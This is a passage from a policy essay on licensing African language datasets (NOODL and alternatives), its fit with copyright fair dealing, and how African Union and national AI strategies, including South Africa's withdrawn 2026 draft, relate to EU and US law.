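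At Omino's 2025 talk, the chair asked the lawyers present whether a licence could distinguish between users by geography, and Omino replied, "why can't you?" She said the tiers were meant to make the playing field fair. That is a reason to treat users differently, but it doesn't explain why national income should be the test. In their paper, she and Okorie say that geography and economic status are only one option, and that different sectors may need different rules.

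Other projects already divide users differently from NOODL. Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, based its Esethu licence on NOODL but separates Africa from the rest of the world, so China and Brazil fall in the same group as the United States. NaijaVoices, a collection of more than 1,800 hours of Nigerian speech, instead separates users by purpose. According to *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, research access is free, and commercial users make agreements that send support back to the language communities. This seems to address Okorie's complaint more directly, since she objects to companies profiting from donated data. The drawback is that somebody must decide what counts as commercial, which has long been a problem for users of CC BY-NC.

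### Can it be combined with other licences?

Developers often need to combine several small datasets to get enough material in one African language. Licences that require sharing on the same terms make this difficult. If a researcher merges a NOODL dataset with a CC BY-SA one and publishes the result, each licence requires its own terms or compatible ones. CC BY-SA conflicts with NOODL's benefit duty because it allows anyone to sell the data anywhere without paying. The researcher may have to publish the two parts separately.

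Okorie and Omino accept that another licence adds to the confusion, but argue that this is no reason to leave unfair terms in place. They call for better guidance, standard exchange conditions and tools that check whether licences are compatible. They also want funders to let grant holders choose among licences.

However, compatibility tools cannot compare terms that nobody wrote down, and missing licences are common in the Lab's records on 249 African NLP projects. Students have also used these records to publish legal risk scores, but the scores depend on rules the students chose, so they do not measure how likely a dispute is.

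In its account of the talks, Creative Commons criticises its own licences, saying that by design they cannot prevent extractive reuse once material is open. It also questions its past work with funders to standardise on CC BY or CC0. It has not criticised NOODL for dividing the field, and sees room for licences like it alongside its own. Okorie, Marivate and Omino helped convene the talks, so the account is better evidence that they have persuaded an influential organisation than that NOODL works.

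### Who speaks for a community?

The dataset's provider and the community may be different, though Okorie and Omino often write as if they were the same. The licence gives the benefit to the provider, which could be a university, a company or a charity, and the clauses CIPIT describes do not require the provider to pass anything on. Omino said in her talk that the licence ensures a benefit for the community. Tarkowski notes that the licence's creators envision the community deciding what to ask for, but that the licence contains no such provision.

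The Dholuo project shows how a careful provider can involve a community in licensing. Community representatives learned about the licensing options in workshops and helped to choose NOODL. Even so, 59 of the language's four to five million speakers made the recordings. Maseno University says that the Dholuo community "has been chosen" to try a new kind of licence with Mozilla, so the experiment did not begin with a request from Dholuo speakers in general. The Lingala dataset has recordings from two people, though some 25 million use the language.

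Okorie and Omino's project offers a partial remedy, the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet. Contributors write down who did what and agree on percentages at the start, much as songwriters do with royalties. This can stop a university from keeping everything, provided the sheet lists the speakers as contributors. It does not help decide what, if anything, the provider owes the millions who speak the language but took no part.

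### Does NOODL fit with fair dealing?

In her work on fair dealing, Okorie wants to limit what the owner of a work can control, but the NOODL licence gives owners more control. She and Omino do not reconcile the two in their paper on the licence.

The aims are compatible. Okorie's case against the SABC relies on its duties as a public broadcaster. The speakers in a NOODL dataset have no such duties, and the users who must give something back are in rich countries. A court that accepted her reasoning could favour researchers over the SABC and still side with a village that had recorded its own stories.

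The legal tools are harder to reconcile, because the more broadly courts read copyright exceptions, the less NOODL can require under copyright. Okorie and Omino quote an old English judgment, under which a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful", so a person whose use is already lawful does not need one. If fair dealing lets a Pretoria researcher copy the SABC's articles, it may also let a researcher from a rich country, working in South Africa, copy a NOODL text collection without providing a benefit. Speech has more protection in South Africa, because the research exception in the 1978 Act leaves out sound recordings. In the United States, a company could argue that training is fair use and ignore the tiers.

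A contract could close this gap, at least against people who accept one to download the data. But the SABC could put similar terms on its archive, and the Jehovah's Witnesses' website already prohibited text and data mining. If private terms can override a copyright exception for a community, they can also do so for a broadcaster. Okorie would need a rule that treats the two differently, perhaps one that stops public bodies from contracting out of the research exception but lets communities set conditions. Neither NOODL nor fair dealing provides such a rule, so it would probably require legislation.

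## What should African AI strategies do, and how far should they follow EU or US law?

Governments would have to make any rule that stopped public broadcasters from contracting out of copyright exceptions while letting communities set conditions. Most African governments that have dealt with AI so far have written a strategy setting out aims and planned projects, but have not passed accompanying laws. Okorie wants intellectual property to have a larger place in this policy work. She also wants African answers, which raises the question of how much governments should borrow from EU or US law.

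### Which African Union documents can bind states?

The main continental document is the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) of the African Union (AU). Its implementation period is 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD's database entry for the strategy (2026). Two older AU documents also matter for data and intellectual property.

| Document | Main content on data and intellectual property | Can it bind states? |
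|---|---|---|
| Continental AI Strategy (2024) | Aims for open and diverse datasets, respect for intellectual property rights, and more similar laws across regions | No |
| Data Policy Framework (2022) | Guidance on national data laws and on moving data between African countries | No |
| AfCFTA IP Protocol (2023) | Common rules on copyright, patents and other rights, and on traditional knowledge | Yes, but only states that ratify it, and only once 22 have done so |

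In the sixth of the strategy's fifteen action areas, the AU wants high-quality datasets and treats open-format data as critical. In the tenth, it wants AI that respects intellectual property rights. These aims conflict when a broadcaster owns the news that a researcher wants to label and publish. CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa*, a review from July 2026, finds that the strategy sets no standards on ownership, infringement or the licensing of training data. The emphasis on open data is also in tension with Okorie and Omino's argument that identical open terms favour whoever has the most computers and money.

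The AU asks its members to review their laws and to harmonise intellectual property rules by region. Africa has two regional bodies for this, the mostly English-speaking ARIPO and the mostly French-speaking OAPI. CIPIT warns that differences in language and colonial history have long kept them from working together, and a proposed continent-wide organisation has never opened. South Africa and Nigeria, the two countries whose law Okorie has studied most closely, belong to neither body.

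The AfCFTA IP Protocol could apply to both countries and, as a treaty, could impose duties that a strategy cannot. Okorie's project plans to work with the AU, the free trade area and both regional bodies, according to AI4D's *Catalyzing AI's potential in Africa through intellectual property innovation*. It will have to deal with many documents. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2025) analysed 99 AU texts and found that most were broad digital policies or communiqués, with non-binding mandates and overlapping drafts.

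### Intellectual property in the national strategies

At least fourteen African states had a national AI strategy or a draft of one in July 2025. CIPIT cites a count of at least thirteen, but that list leaves out Côte d'Ivoire, whose 2024 strategy CIPIT goes on to review. Onunwa and Shehu scored twenty countries in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* and found that over half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, laws or a way to monitor progress.

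CIPIT examined seven strategies, including drafts. It chose them because they deal with intellectual property or related reforms, so the review cannot show how common such provisions are.

| Country | Main point on intellectual property |
|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | Update the law to cover rights in AI-generated works |
| Ghana | Review and clarify copyright and patent law |
| Kenya | Review the law, and count AI-related patents, trade marks and copyrights |
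| Lesotho | Update the law and clarify who owns works that AI helped to make |
| Mauritius | Leave all rights with the private developer, even if the government gave support |
| Nigeria | Apply existing copyright, trade mark and patent laws to algorithms and models |
| Zambia | Develop ways to protect AI innovations |

Almost all of this concerns what developers produce. None of the seven governments settles whether developers need a licence for the material they train on, the question that stopped work on JW300 and held up the Pretoria group. The Mauritian principle also leaves little room for benefit-sharing, because a company that built a speech model with public money and volunteers' recordings would keep all the rights in it.

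Counting registrations could lead Kenya to reward the wrong thing. The number of registered copyrights is a poor measure of what Kenyans have created, because copyright arises without registration. Owning a right also doesn't guarantee any income from it. Mikioni (2025), in *The 2nd Conference on the State of Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, reports that Okorie said in a Nairobi keynote that owning intellectual property was not enough, and that Africans must work out how to use it to their advantage.

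CIPIT still thinks the strategies can shape later law. It draws on a theory by the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in which how "hard" a law is depends on whether it creates obligations, how precise it is, and whether it gives a court or other body power to interpret and enforce it. The African strategies score low on all three, but governments can agree on such documents quickly and change them as they learn more. According to CIPIT, a strategy can put an issue on the official agenda, give separate institutions a reason to coordinate, and show courts and legislators the government's position.

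Its best example is a model law on access to information, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2013. The model law was not binding, but it influenced statutes in several countries. The comparison makes the AI strategies look more useful than they are, because a parliament can adopt clauses from a model law, while a promise to "review and clarify" copyright gives a drafter almost no guidance. The model reforms that Okorie's project has promised would be closer to the 2013 example.

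### The ten-country study

Okorie's IDRC-funded project began with a study of existing law. The project launched in Pretoria on 25 February 2026 at an event that included a roundtable of intellectual property regulators. The *State of intellectual property governance of artificial intelligence in Africa Report* (2026) followed on 23 March. Its authors come from the University of Pretoria and Penguide Advisory, Okorie's consultancy.

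The study covers Cameroon, Ghana, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe. It examines how copyright, trade mark and patent law apply to AI systems, from development to use. It assesses whether the law is clear and adequate on using protected material to develop AI and on using AI to create new material. It also assesses how far national strategies have begun to deal with the problems.

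Only four of the study's ten countries (Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) were on the July 2025 list of states with an AI strategy or a draft of one. The study usefully complements CIPIT's review because developers in Kampala or Windhoek have to follow copyright law whether or not their government has published an AI plan. Both studies cover Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, and together they cover fourteen countries.

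The project's organisers already have a view on what governments should do. Their aim, according to the University of Pretoria's launch announcement, *Catalyzing AI innovation in Africa through IP*, is to move intellectual property "nearer to the centre" of AI governance. The study can show where the law is unclear, but other researchers would be better placed to judge whether intellectual property deserves that position ahead of, say, electricity or computing power.

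### South Africa and Nigeria in 2026

South Africa has no national AI policy in force. The government published a draft on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. The draft identified intellectual property as a critical area, particularly the use of copyrighted material, according to Mondaq's *Why you need to engage and comment*.

The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew South Africa's draft AI policy on 26 April after his department confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) says at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. The law firm infers that somebody used AI to write the draft and didn't check the output. In June the cabinet approved the withdrawal so that officials could rework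 the policy, SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports.

Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the redraft of South Africa's AI policy is due before cabinet by March 2027, and that the public can comment only after that. In late November, the officials redrafting it told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief its members. Whitehead (2026) also reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that MPs are considering a dedicated AI Act.

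Nigeria has a strategy but had no binding AI statute in June 2026, as Godwin Agaba Ochube pointed out in allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026). He argues that the country's 2023 data protection law covers what happens to personal data but largely doesn't cover what AI systems do with it. The government's information technology agency has drafted an AI code of practice. The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, has also launched a vision for a new public institution, according to Whitehead's *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* (2026).

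Adetokunbo Abiola raises a problem similar to Okorie's in allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026). He asks who owns a Nigerian's voice once a company has used it to train a voice-cloning system, and argues that release forms make the recording an asset of whoever funded the project. Nigeria's strategy, as CIPIT summarises it, protects the rights of people who develop algorithms and models, but a speaker who donates a recording gets only what the release form offers.

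### What does Okorie say about foreign models?

Okorie calls for African answers, but she has criticised foreign law less than that might suggest. Her most direct statement on it is in the Carnegie article, where she and Marivate write that copyright and privacy laws may need reform, or that Africa may need a dedicated law, citing the EU's AI Act as an example. They neither recommend copying the Act nor warn against doing so. They prefer contracts for now because legislation takes so long, and that reasoning led to NOODL.

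They warn in a footnote that people who join a meeting already under way tend "to adopt existing agendas and considerations" or risk being accused of wanting to destroy the progress already made. The footnote is about openness, which they think richer countries had made a condition of including the rest of the world in debates on responsible AI. The warning also applies to legislation, though they do not make that argument.

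Okorie's IDRC project works from the hypothesis that "Afrocentric" intellectual property frameworks can encourage innovation and make data governance fairer, according to Open AIR. The project is meant to test this hypothesis, which does not exclude borrowing from EU or US law. In a book chapter, she argues that intellectual property law should not restrict innovation by imposing particular forms of protection, according to CIPIT's April 2026 policy brief, *Rethinking Ownership, Authorship, and Value Creation in Intellectual Property Policy*.

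In her Nairobi keynote, Okorie used company law to consider who should answer for AI agents, systems that act with little supervision. She argued that courts can convict a company's directors even though the company is a separate legal person, so the people responsible for an AI agent could also go to prison. This approach would extend rules that African countries already have.

Okorie readily draws on foreign law in her legal work. Her fair dealing argument relies on Canadian and American rulings, and she expected the proposed fair use clause to help that argument. Fair dealing came to South Africa and Nigeria from Britain. Her practice suggests a sensible test, which is to judge a rule mainly by what it would do in an African country rather than where it came from.

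In a blunter April brief for CIPIT, Cynthia Nzuki describes Africa as a "standard taker", a place that adopts rules made elsewhere, and urges governments to move beyond imported legal models that entrench data extraction. She recommends that they adopt tiered licences like NOODL as a regulatory standard and require consent and payment for using Indigenous knowledge. The brief draws heavily on Okorie and Omino, and the same programme funded it and Okorie's project, so it adds little independent support for her position.

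### Which foreign rules would help?

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and provides for checks on high-risk ones before they reach the market, monitoring afterwards, and penalties. Polity's *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026), a commentary by lawyers who work with British and EU data law, criticises South Africa's withdrawn draft for borrowing the Act's language of risk without its binding rules. Under the draft, a company could describe its system as high-risk and face no consequences.

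This is the best argument against relying on strategies. If companies sell the same systems in Lagos and Lisbon, but only people in Lisbon can count on an inspection and a penalty, a locally written strategy leaves Nigerians worse off. An inspection might catch the problem Abiola describes, in which lenders' models are trained mostly on data from salaried Android users in Lagos and so rate a trader with a cheap phone and an irregular income as a bad risk. He wants banks to test their fraud-detection models against local patterns before using them. Nigeria could borrow the duty to test from EU law, but the tests would have to be designed for Nigerian conditions.

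Enforcing such a duty costs money. Abiola cites figures from Nigeria's technology agency suggesting that more than 56% of government IT projects fail to meet expectations, so it is doubtful that the state could inspect complex AI systems soon. A short law covering a few dangerous uses, with a regulator able to enforce it, would probably protect people better than a full copy of the AI Act.

Other EU rules matter more for Okorie's own questions. The AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the models' training data. A similar African rule would help the providers of NOODL datasets, who now have little chance of finding out that a company has used their recordings. It would help less if the summaries named only the largest sources.

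The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Others with lawful access may do so too, unless the owner has reserved the right. Contracts cannot override the exception for research organisations. A similar rule in South Africa would largely settle the dispute with the SABC over training, since the broadcaster could not use its terms to prevent the copying. It would also cover the audio and video that the 1978 Act leaves out, but it would not let the Pretoria group publish the articles in a dataset.

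But the same rule would weaken NOODL, because a European university with lawful access to a Dholuo collection could mine it for research without providing a benefit. Okorie would need to limit the protection against contracts to material held by public bodies. American fair use could cover commercial developers as well as universities, but nobody can be sure it applies without going to court, which few African language projects can afford.

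### Who gets to decide?

African governments are not always free to choose how far to follow EU law. A Kenyan company that sells an AI system in the EU has to follow the EU's AI Act whatever Kenya decides. The EU also issues adequacy decisions, which determine which countries protect personal data well enough to receive it from the EU without further safeguards.

Some African organisations would rather gain a say in these decisions than build a separate system. In May 2026, the Kenyan group Lawyers Hub launched a report on cooperation with Europe, according to TechTrendsKE's *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa’s Growing Influence in AI Policy* (2026). The report recommends giving Africans a part in the adequacy process and creating a $200 million fund to help African countries govern AI, as iAfrica reports. France's development agency helped produce the report, which may have led it to favour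 cooperation over independence. Even so, taking part in the process would address Okorie and Marivate's warning about joining a meeting late, because Africans could influence the agenda before it was fixed.

Evidence of direct copying at AU level is limited. The Bennett School found only scattered references to European or American approaches in its 99 documents, though drafters can borrow an idea without naming its source.

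Excluding affected people at home from policymaking may be a greater danger than copying policy from abroad. A government can write its own policy and still ignore the people who record the speech, label the data or live with a lender's decision. South Africa's redraft carries this risk because the cabinet will see the text before the public can comment on it. A national policy written without those groups could repeat the mistake that Okorie and Marivate see in uniform open licences.
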